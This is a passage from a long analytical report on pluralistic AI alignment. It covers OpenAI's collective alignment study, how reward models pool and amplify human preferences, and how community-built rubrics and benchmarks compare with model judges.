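| Let the model tailor political content more closely to its audience | Refused | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale. | The model must not target individuals or demographic groups. |
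| Let consenting adults generate erotica | Deferred | Safe release needs more research and product work. | The restriction remains, with a note that OpenAI is exploring a change. |

The adopted change is modest. According to OwnYourAI, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. A reader might have wondered whether a speech for one candidate counted as general. The new text keeps the ban on targeted manipulation, allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", and adds that the rule is the same for every topic, politician, party and campaign. In one example in the October version, the model agrees to write a speech explaining why Candidate X is the best choice.

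OpenAI probably adopted other changes too, since OwnYourAI presents this as only one of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025 credit collective alignment with several improvements to the Model Spec but don't list them.

Two more passages in the October version of the Model Spec cover topics where the study found gaps. In one, the model writes a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, with a note that it is allowed to criticise pseudoscientific practices. The other deals with indirect expressions of suicidal intent and includes the example about the rope. The suicide passage may have another origin, because OpenAI was also expanding its mental-health guidance that autumn and consulting experts on how GPT-5 should respond to distress. Neither passage mentions the study's participants, so those who argued for either change can't tell from the Model Spec whether their arguments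 had any effect.

### The argument over the refusals

OpenAI's main defence is that participants judged each response in isolation. Someone ranking four erotic stories doesn't have to consider whether children might access them or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

The Model Spec's treatment of political persuasion illustrates what participants couldn't see. A 41-year-old father of two tells the model that he may vote for Candidate X and asks it to change his mind. Arguments tailored to his age and interests might be what he wants, and a participant who saw only this conversation could sensibly rank them first. OpenAI instructs the model to offer general arguments instead, because a campaigner could pretend to be the voter they want to manipulate. A participant can't tell from a single conversation whether the user is genuine or how many similar requests the same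 person has made.

This is a strong reason not to turn rankings directly into rules, but it also weakens the evidence of agreement. OpenAI reports the 80% as a sign that people largely agree with the Model Spec, yet participants who agreed with the ranker on fairness or objectivity hadn't weighed any trade-offs either.

The isolation was also part of the study's design, which OpenAI could have changed. It could have explained the danger of mass targeting and asked people to rank the responses again, or shown them the proposed rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published six months before the study, describes pilots in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as examples of model behaviour. OpenAI did not repeat that step in the study, so nobody knows whether participants would still want tailored persuasion after hearing the case against it, or would accept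 the refusal.

The decision on erotica involved less conflict, because participants supported a change that OpenAI already had in mind. According to a note in the Model Spec, users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version appeared in May 2024. The study also found support among a broader group, but OpenAI still decided the outcome based on its concerns about safe release.

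Participants didn't check the adopted changes either, so the study lacked member checking. OpenAI says its interpretation therefore "may not perfectly match their intent", and that the only way to be sure would be to ask people about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. The automated loop makes this omission more serious, because a change can pass the loop's test merely by altering how one model ranks a set of responses. OpenAI also worries that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate, since people will find those parts hard to interpret.

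Outsiders can do some of the checking, because OpenAI published the participants' input as a dataset. They could look for groups of participants who consistently disagreed with GPT-5's rankings, or replace GPT-5 with another ranker to see which gaps persist. But better data can't settle whether OpenAI should have the final say.

### After the first round

OpenAI says that training can lag behind changes to the Model Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It also says that training can accidentally teach a model something inconsistent with the document. The people who ranked responses in 2025 therefore influenced the behaviour OpenAI intends, which may not match how its models behave. OpenAI hasn't reported a follow-up in which those people judged a model trained on the amended text.

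In March 2026 OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it was investing in. Since the study, it has added guidance to the Model Spec on signs of delusion and mania (October 2025), principles for teenage users (December 2025), and advice on handling false premises (August 2026). OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these updates to collective alignment in its release notes, although public comments may have influenced them in other ways. Its summaries of the December and August updates also list no change to the rule on political targeting or the restriction on erotica for adults.

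## From preference labels to a reward model

OpenAI turned people's rankings into amendments that anyone can read. Developers more often use such judgments to train a reward model, without writing down any rules. Training a language model on the reward model's scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference labels usually come from people, but a model can also produce them by applying a constitution's principles.

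### What a label keeps

A preference label records a prompt, two responses and which response the person chose, but not why they chose it, whom they had in mind, how strongly they felt, or what would have changed their choice.

Suppose four people compare two replies to a tenant who is behind on rent. All four choose reply A, so their labels are identical. But the first likes reply A's warm tone, the second likes that it names a legal deadline, the third barely sees a difference, and the fourth thinks reply B could get the tenant evicted.

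More comparisons can recover some of the reasons. If people keep choosing replies that name the deadline, even when those replies are cold, a reward model can learn that deadlines matter more than warmth. But more labels of the same kind won't show how strongly anyone felt, or which labels came from tenants and which from landlords.

The invented remark from the domestic-abuse workshop was "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this." If response A asks about safety and response B advises leaving at once, the preference label records only that A was preferred to B. A reward model trained on this label could learn to favour safety questions or, if A is also shorter, could equally learn to favour shorter replies.

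### From labels to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward, r, and assumes that the probability of A beating B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, and the chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. If a share p of people prefer A, the formula can be reversed to find the gap:

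r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For a 70/30 split, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.847. Only the gap is meaningful, since adding 5 to both rewards would leave every prediction unchanged.

In practice, a reward model is usually a neural network. Most pairs in its training data have only one label, so the network must estimate from similar pairs how often people would choose each response.

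The gap measures how consistently people choose A, not how much they care. It is 0.847 if 70 people slightly prefer A and 30 think A could get someone hurt, and it is the same if the 70 feel strongly and the 30 barely mind.

### How 70% becomes 99.98%

Developers normally restrain the next stage of training, because a language model that pursues reward freely may find odd responses that the reward model overrates. They subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. Training then tries to maximise

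average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the model's responses, is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β).

If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, the ratio of A to B becomes e^(0.847/0.1), or about 4,800 to 1. The model then gives A about 99.98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for narrower majorities.

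| People who prefer A | Reward gap | A's share with β = 1 | A's share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 70% | 99.98% |

With β at 1, the model would reproduce the split in opinion. A weaker penalty exaggerates the split, so the model strongly favors one answer even when opinion is nearly tied.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the split exactly, A and B are the only possible responses, both start out equally likely, and training reaches the optimum. Real training covers many prompts at once and usually stops short of the optimum, so the actual share is unlikely to be exactly 99.98%. Even an unequal start might not help the minority much. If the original model gave A only 1% of the time, A's optimal share would still be about 98%.

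Direct preference optimisation, which Bell and colleagues used, is based on the same formula and has the same optimum under these assumptions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presents evidence that standard training might make a model's range of answers less like a population's range of opinion.

This concentration is harmless if the 30% mistakenly chose the worse response, but not if they are people who need a different answer.

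### Pooling people who need different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model. This includes the labeller's identity and the instruction the labeller followed, which varies when a dataset combines judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness.

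In one hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little time but may keep a poorer student from learning how to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a term borrowed from a voting rule that here means the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score, with a mild penalty on large scores.

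Suppose the company compares three responses, and 70% of the labellers come from high-income families. Suppose also that everyone within an income group ranks the responses the same way.

| Response | High-income labellers (70%) | Low-income labellers (30%) | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits the grant | First | Last, and unacceptable | 70% |
| B: explains the grant briefly | Second | First | 65% |
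| C: opens with a long guide to financial aid | Last | Second | 15% |

A has the highest reward, although the low-income group finds it unacceptable and the high-income group would tolerate B. B's average is 65% because it beats A 30% of the time and C every time.

Borda counting can also favour a compromise. If the high-income share falls to 60%, A's average drops to 60% and B's rises to 70%, so B wins even though most labellers still prefer A to B. This result protects the minority, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it as a known failure of the Borda rule, which can reject an option that beats every other head-to-head.

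That protection depends on C, because without it the 60% majority would make A the winner again. Whoever chooses the responses to compare can therefore change the result without changing anybody's opinion. Labellers can change it too, since B's average would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win if the high-income group falsely ranked C above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences.

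Comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to apply the natural remedy of weighing each preference by how much it matters to the person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds for any method, even with unlimited labels. Their result is less worrying when hidden context affects every response in the same way, like random noise, because then, under fairly mild conditions, the reward model ranks responses by their average value to people. They also caution that giving extra weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since the people who feel most strongly aren't always the ones with most at stake.

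The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, drawing on work by Dai and Fleisig, points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous number of related responses and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result therefore describes which way pooling tends to push a reward model, but can't predict exactly how a commercial chatbot will behave.

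### Keeping the person attached to the label

A dataset can include a column that identifies the labeller, so anyone who uses the data can see which labels came from the same person. Kirk and colleagues made this a central feature of PRISM, which they released in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people, who compared responses in their own conversations with a range of language models.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) argues that this isn't enough if the responses are too similar. The researchers, who worked mainly at Meta, began by surveying 15,000 people, nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was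 balanced.

The survey focused on two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values around the world. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. People within each country varied widely on both. When the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards reason and autonomy. Only 41% of the people surveyed fell within the models' range.

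This similarity limits what a reward model can learn from labels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious labeller can only choose the least unsuitable, and the reward model learns nothing about the reply that person wanted.

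Developers usually produce candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Only 15% of the sets of four made this way included a response that expressed traditional values, and more randomness didn't reliably help. When the researchers asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

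One experiment tested whether more varied candidate responses help training. It used PRISM's prompts but replaced the human labellers with a model judge that favoured one chosen value, such as tradition. After fine-tuning on ordinary candidates, models beat their original versions only about half the time, even when the candidates came from PRISM's 21 models. With more varied candidates, the win rate rose to around 70–90%. Because the same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference once suitable responses are available, but not that real people would be satisfied with what it learned.

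Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset. Its labels came from 3,603 people rather than the 15,000 in the survey. The table compares it with PRISM and HH, an older dataset from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
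| Can users group labels by person? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least 10 labellers | None | None | 2,582 |
| Written feedback | None | On conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

The prompts with many labellers are especially useful for studying disagreement. If two people judge different prompts, nobody can tell whether their labels differ because of the people or the prompts. The written feedback also records some of the labellers' reasons, which labels alone would leave out. For example, one labeller preferred a reply about children because it recognised that each child develops at their own pace.

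The labeller and reason columns affect a model only if the builder uses them. Standard Bradley–Terry training ignores them, so it would pool the preferences in Community Alignment just as it pools those in HH.

### What rating scales and majority votes change

Builders also choose how to collect and combine judgments. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts. Participants used a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that a response was, for example, toxic, emotionally aware or helpful. Each response had about three raters on average, and the raters differed in 85% of cases.

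The researchers trained seven small open models on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the score fell from its level before this training.

| Version of the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
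| One rating chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it by 22% more than the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that builders shouldn't discard disagreement among raters as noise, because it contains useful information.

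Averaging complicates that conclusion because it worked almost as well as keeping raters separate, even though it combines them into one number. Suppose two people "disagree" that a response is toxic and a third "strongly agrees". A majority vote records "disagree", but the average is "neutral", so the third person's objection still affects the result. The improvement may come largely from keeping the strength of people's judgments, which averaging does, rather than from keeping the raters separate.

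The amount of data also differed. Keeping every rating gave about three ratings per response, taking a majority vote left one, and requiring full agreement removed many responses. The researchers derived the shorter scales from the five-point answers and dropped neutral answers from the two-point version. People given only two options from the start might have answered differently.

In Ali and colleagues' regression, men's odds of giving a response a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic than women did, which is easy to misread. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were about 27% higher than liberals' for emotional awareness and 27.9% higher for sensitivity. In the abstract, they attach the 27.9% figure to emotional awareness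 and describe it as a difference in ratings.

Lower toxicity is also a narrow test of whether a model represents people fairly, because a model that gave everyone the same bland refusal would do well on it. The study shows that choices about scales and votes can change a model considerably, but it can't show which choice the raters would have wanted.

### Rewards that preserve disagreement

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how each individual labeller would judge a new case. The developer then decides who sits on an imaginary jury, and the system combines their predicted judgments. In the college example, a jury that matched the customers would have seven high-income members out of ten and would choose A over B, while a jury with equal numbers from each group would be tied. The developer still decides whose judgments count, but has to state that decision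 openly, where others can challenge it.

The predictions may be poor for people with little data. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 language models on nearly 7,000 communities from the discussion site Reddit. Given a description of a community and about four possible comments, the best model identified the community's favourite 40% of the time. The models did worse at predicting how opinion was spread across the comments, and they were less accurate for small communities. Lin and Wei had to estimate opinion from Reddit votes, and newer models may do better. Still, the groups whose views are most likely to be lost when labels are pooled may also be the hardest to simulate.

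A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues that comes closest to this, models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by a single definition, although the groups had applied different standards, so a better score doesn't make a model better for everyone. People also disagreed within each group. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A group's reward model can therefore fail to reflect the views of a minority within the group.

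The labels don't supply a common scale for the groups' scores, so the developer has to choose one before combining them. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its Bradley–Terry predictions, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. This matters if the developer tries to be fair by choosing the response whose lowest group score is highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a third method, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns the average and spread of those scores. A wide spread suggests that hidden context, such as the labeller's identity, affects how people judge the response.

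The researchers tested the method on HH, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models received both sets of labels with nothing to mark which was which. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses explained, which was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the two together. The lower figure for the combined labels showed that they followed more than one standard.

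The researchers also checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. One distributional version did so 32.1% of the time using its average scores, but only 13.4% of the time using a score near the bottom of each response's range. The distributional version was 66.2% accurate on ordinary helpfulness questions, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

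Penalising responses that divided labellers worked well here because those responses were often harmful. The same rule would also penalise a disputed response that a minority badly needs.

### Choosing the default answer

One objection to all these methods is that keeping disagreement in the reward may only postpone the decision that pooling makes immediately. A chatbot must still respond when it knows nothing about the user, so someone has to choose the jury's members, the weights for separate rewards, or the rule for picking a response from a range of scores.

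*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests three ways for a model to reflect disagreement, each of which changes what the default has to do:

- The model can present a range of reasonable answers. This suits a question about the ethics of eating meat, but a long list of options may not help someone who needs to act quickly.
- The model can adapt to a chosen perspective. The user must then reveal that perspective or let the model guess it, and the model still needs an answer for users who do neither.
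- The model can give different answers in the same proportions as a population would. With a 70/30 split, three users in ten would get the minority's answer, but they wouldn't necessarily be the three who need it.

Few researchers have tried to train the last kind of model, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). In one earlier attempt, Feng and colleagues combined the outputs of several community models, weighting each by its community's share of the population. That requires each model to represent its community well, which is difficult to test.

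The objection is right that someone must choose, but a record of the disagreement can lead to a better choice. In the college example, a developer who sees that low-income students reject A can look for a response that both groups accept, or have the chatbot ask whether the student needs financial aid. Pooled labels would show only that people usually prefer A. To write a condition such as "mention the grant unless the student says they don't need aid", the developer also needs people's reasons. A rubric can state that condition directly and reward responses that meet it.

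## From community criteria to automated evaluation

Developers can also use a rubric to test a model without training the model on it. Johnson and colleagues used AI-generated images to study how people's remarks can become criteria and how well a model judge applies those criteria.

Their 27 participants were 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, eight people from Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India. The researchers, some of whom belonged to these communities, chose two culturally important objects for each:

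- For blind and low-vision people, they chose the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille by touch.
- For Kerala, they chose the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.
- For Tamil Nadu, they chose Pallanguzhi, a board game in which players move shells or seeds between pits, and the Mridangam, a drum with a head at each end.

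The researchers asked what makes an image of such an object "culturally appropriate" and let participants decide what that meant.

### From workshop remarks to yes/no criteria

In each workshop, a researcher presented images one at a time and asked participants to imagine a company choosing which ones to use. Participants said whether the company could show each image and why, then listed what a good image must include. Blind participants heard a description of each image, and most brought a sighted friend or relative who could add detail. The descriptions of canes always covered shape, material and colour, which kept them consistent but may have steered the discussion, since six of the seven criteria for canes concern one of those features.

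The researchers separated the visible features that participants mentioned from their reasons for caring about them. The features became yes/no criteria, and the shared reasons became themes. This is the rubric for the guide cane:

| Theme | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The cane must work as an assistive technology that a blind person could use. | It is not deformed. |
| | It has no curved handle. |
| | It is a long stick, about five feet. |
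| | It has white sections. |
| | It has a tip at the bottom. |
| People should not confuse it with objects that mostly sighted people use. | It is not a wooden walking stick. |
| | It has no decorative stripes, like those on a candy cane. |

Participants repeatedly pointed out images in which the cane looked like a walking stick. When a researcher asked them to elaborate, they explained that the people who use walking sticks are mostly sighted, and that such images don't convey the distinct material culture of blindness. Their complaint became the rule against wooden walking sticks, under a theme based on their explanation.

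The themes in this rubric state people's reasons, unlike the theme "Financial Accessibility" in the survey of PhD students, which named only a topic. The researchers included the themes in the model judge's instructions, so the judge could use these reasons as well as people's rules when it assessed a doubtful image.

An image passes only if it meets every criterion, so a cane with a slightly curved handle fails the same as one bent in half. When an image doesn't show enough to judge a criterion, the human annotators count that criterion as met.

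### Disputed features and lost preferences

The researchers left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed. Some participants accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others didn't, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. This omission favors the participants who accepted the tape, because an image of a cane with red tape can now pass. Johnson and colleagues call the decision value-laden and warn that leaving out contested criteria may reproduce dominant views. They also dropped features that participants consistently considered less essential, which left 5 to 10 criteria per object.

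The rubric also left out a preference that participants shared. Some braille notetakers have a QWERTY keyboard and others a braille one. Blind participants consistently preferred images of the braille keyboard, which emphasises touch and supports their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. The researchers cite this preference as an example of what participation contributes, but their rubric accepts either keyboard because a yes/no criterion can't record that one acceptable image is better than another. An image generator that always draws QWERTY keyboards could therefore score as well as one that draws the braille keyboards participants wanted.

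### Comparing the rubrics with participants' judgments

To check the rubrics, the researchers applied them to the 84 workshop images and compared the results with the majority judgment on each. The two matched for over 80% of the images, and the figures for the six objects imply 71 out of 84, or 85%.

The check is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same judgments to write the rubrics. The high match shows that they could condense the workshop discussions into a few criteria and still reproduce most of the verdicts, but not that the criteria would work on unfamiliar images. The researchers acknowledge that a better test would use new images and new judgments.

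The figure also needs a baseline. A majority of participants rejected 60 of the 84 images, so a rubric that rejected every image would have matched the majority 71% of the time. The real rubrics matched it on 11 more images. The Mridangam rubric did no better than the baseline, because it rejected all 16 images and matched the majority on 14 of them.

Participants also disagreed with one another on 33% of the images, from 13% for the Chundan Vallam to 63% for Pallanguzhi. Even a rubric that always matched the majority would therefore contradict at least one participant on each of those images. In the Indian workshops, the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptable, which made the verdicts more lenient than some participants may have intended.

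### Rubrics that a model writes

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, which is much faster than running workshops. Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write one rubric per object and compared these rubrics with what they had learned from the communities.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | What community members said |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Requires a screen or other display for visual feedback | Blind people can't use such a display, and many notetakers don't have one. |
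| Guide cane | Requires a red band near the bottom | Red tape often signals that the user is both deaf and blind. |
| Mridangam | Omits the black circular membrane on each drumhead | The membrane is essential to the drum's sound. |
| Pallanguzhi | Requires seven pits in each row | The number varies between five and seven. |
| Kasavu saree | Accepts cotton or silk | The fabric must be cotton. |

The notetaker error is the most serious, because a generator could satisfy that rubric only by drawing a device with a feature its users can't see. GPT-4o's rubric for the saree was much better and largely agreed with the community's. The researchers conclude that participation matters most for objects that language models understand poorly.

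The comparison covered only one rubric per object, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one would probably be more accurate about facts such as a notetaker not needing a screen. But better factual accuracy wouldn't be enough to predict which of two accurate images blind people would prefer, such as a notetaker with a braille keyboard or one with a QWERTY keyboard.

The researchers suggest a cheaper procedure in which community members first review a rubric written by a model, and developers hold full workshops if the rubric differs greatly from what the members know. This review would catch the screen, but it might also anchor people to the model's list, much as the seed statements may have influenced the 2023 vote on Anthropic's public constitution.

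### The model judge and a judge that always says no

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the community rubrics. They used five image generators to make 50 new images of each object, 300 in all. For each object, the researcher who had led the workshops also applied the rubric by hand. GPT-4o agreed with that person's final verdict on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object.

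Those percentages sound high, but most of the images were bad. A judge that ignored the images and always answered "inappropriate" would agree with the researcher on every image the researcher had rejected:

agreement = 100% − share of images the researcher accepted.

The table compares this imaginary judge with GPT-4o. The last column shows how often a second researcher, who hadn't worked with the participants, reached the same verdict as the first.

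| Object | Accepted by the first researcher | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement of a judge that always rejects | Second researcher's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 88% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

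A judge that rejects every image beats GPT-4o on four objects, ties with it on the saree and loses only on the guide cane. Johnson and colleagues point out how few images were appropriate but don't make this comparison.

GPT-4o is still more useful than a judge that always rejects, which would never accept a good image. It accepted 84% of the good canes and 87% of the good sarees, but only 22% of the good Pallanguzhi boards. These percentages are based on few images, since the first researcher accepted only six sarees and nine boards.

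GPT-4o accepted about 10 of the 50 notetaker images, averaged over five runs. These included only two or three of the four that the first researcher had accepted. If a company published every notetaker image GPT-4o accepted, about three-quarters would fail the community's rubric. GPT-4o also accepted 17% of the Chundan Vallam images, none of which was appropriate.

### Where the judge fails

A final verdict can be right for the wrong reason. An image of a notetaker might have both a laptop screen and meaningless braille, and a judge that notices only the screen will still reject it correctly. Johnson and colleagues therefore also measured agreement on each of the 48 criteria. It was above 80% on 44% of them but below 50% on five, about a tenth:

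| Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Valid braille cells on the notetaker | 39% |
| Leather straps connecting the Mridangam's heads | 39% |
| Correct shape of the Chundan Vallam's stern | 43% |
| No detailed patterns on the Mridangam's body | 44% |
| Animal skin on the Mridangam's heads | 46% |

Most of these criteria require the judge to recognise a precise shape or arrangement, or to infer a material from its appearance. They are also the kind of detail workshops contribute. The researcher found valid braille in 10% of the notetaker images, while GPT-4o found it in 66%.

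This weakness could matter more as image generators improve. OpenAI's GPT Image-1 produced the only acceptable notetakers in the test, and every notetaker it got wrong had invalid braille. A generator that has fixed its obvious mistakes may be left with the errors this judge tends to miss, and its scores would then overstate the quality of its images.

High agreement on a criterion also needs to be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 98% of images about whether a cane had white sections, but every cane had them, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. It accepted the pit size in every Pallanguzhi image, including those where the pits were too small, and still reached 84% agreement.

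The researchers wanted to know whether an ordinary model would work without special preparation, and they didn't revise the criteria to suit it. Newer models, clearer wording or example images might do better. But any test of them should include enough cases that meet each criterion and enough that fail it. Otherwise a judge can score well by giving the same answer every time.

Clearer wording would help people too. On the guide cane, GPT-4o matched the workshop leader more often than the second researcher did, partly because the second researcher took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two white sections, while the leader would have accepted one. On the saree's criterion against "heavy embellishments", the two researchers agreed only 58% of the time. The leader knew from the workshop that participants liked a patterned gold border, while the second researcher thought the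 criterion banned all embellishment. Because the participants' preference wasn't written into the criterion, neither a colleague nor a model could take it into account.

None of the participants judged the 300 new images. The study therefore shows how closely GPT-4o matches the people who wrote the rubrics, but not how closely it matches the communities.

### A benchmark from a survey of LGBTQ+ people

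A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Before model judges became common, researchers often automated benchmarks by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to different sentences. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test for bias against LGBTQ+ people. The researchers asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had personally harmed them, whereas earlier bias benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs had relied on crowdworkers from the general public.

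The researchers read all the answers, coded the most common kinds of discrimination by hand and wrote 182 short phrases, such as the claim that a group is "faking their identity". They combined these phrases with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and nine identities. They paired each sentence with one about a straight or cisgender (not transgender) person. The benchmark contains 45,540 pairs, or about 250 for each phrase.

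Combining terms and names to generate sentences made the test large but added no community input. It also gave some identities more weight than others in the overall score. For example, the researchers combined "bisexual" with every name, but "lesbian" only with female and nonbinary names. The number of pairs for an identity therefore depends partly on the rules for building sentences, rather than on how much harm people reported.

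The score is

bias score = pairs in which the model favours the sentence about LGBTQ+ people ÷ all pairs × 100,

so 50 means that the model favours neither side. The average over 20 models was 66.5. By identity, the averages ranged from 60.0 for "queer" to 75.9 for "asexual", differences that a test treating LGBTQ+ people as one group would have missed. All the models, which included BERT and GPT-2, are now obsolete. The method also requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for their chatbots.

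Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics, many from people opposing anti-trans laws. The average bias score fell from 66.5 to 49.5, compared with 57.2 after training on news articles. This suggests that training on text from community members can reduce the bias the test measures. But not every model ended near the neutral score of 50. One scored 70.3, and another scored 36.7, meaning it applied the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. The researchers warn that a low score doesn't prove a model has no harmful stereotypes. The test covers only these phrases in these templates, and most of the people who supplied the stereotypes were American.

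### Health questions in three Indian languages

More recent benchmarks can assess complete answers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tested health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The project, Samiksha, brought together Microsoft Research India, CIP and Karya, an organisation that offers paid data work to people with few opportunities.

The work had three stages:

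1. The researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. They turned their notes into eight topics and a catch-all category.
2. Fifteen paid workers, all native speakers who used chatbots, wrote 810 questions, divided equally among the three languages. One asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. Another asked what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.
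3. Twenty-three paid workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged answers from three language models. They rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose the better answer in each pair. They also recorded spoken explanations.

The researchers didn't write a correct answer for each question. They argue that many of the questions have no single right answer, and that reference answers could bring back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid. This approach suits questions about choosing between family advice and hospital practice, but it makes factual mistakes harder to detect. The workers found accuracy difficult to rate. Their scores show what everyday users think of the answers, which a doctor might judge differently.

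The researchers left much of the detail in the health organisations' advice out of the rubric. The organisations had said that a good response should begin by asking for missing context, because people often leave important details out of their first question. They also wanted a reassuring tone and attention to a person's family circumstances. Each answer in the test had to stand alone, so the researchers reduced this advice to four general criteria. One criterion is whether an answer "directly address[es] the question", which could penalise a response that first asks for missing context, as the organisations recommended.

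Hamna and colleagues also gave the rating and comparison tasks to two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model that was among the three under test. The judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the workers' scores varied about four times as much relative to their average. Each judge's scores correlated with the workers' at only about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at about 0.40, so agreement between models is weak evidence that either agrees with people.

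A low correlation doesn't prove the judges were wrong in every case, because people's ratings also vary, and there is little variation to compare when nearly all scores are high. The judges did better at broad rankings, where both agreed with the workers in putting Meta's Llama 3.1 last. But in the direct comparisons, the workers preferred answers from Alibaba's Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's. Sarvam-M, the other judge, also preferred Qwen3's answers, so it didn't simply favour its own.

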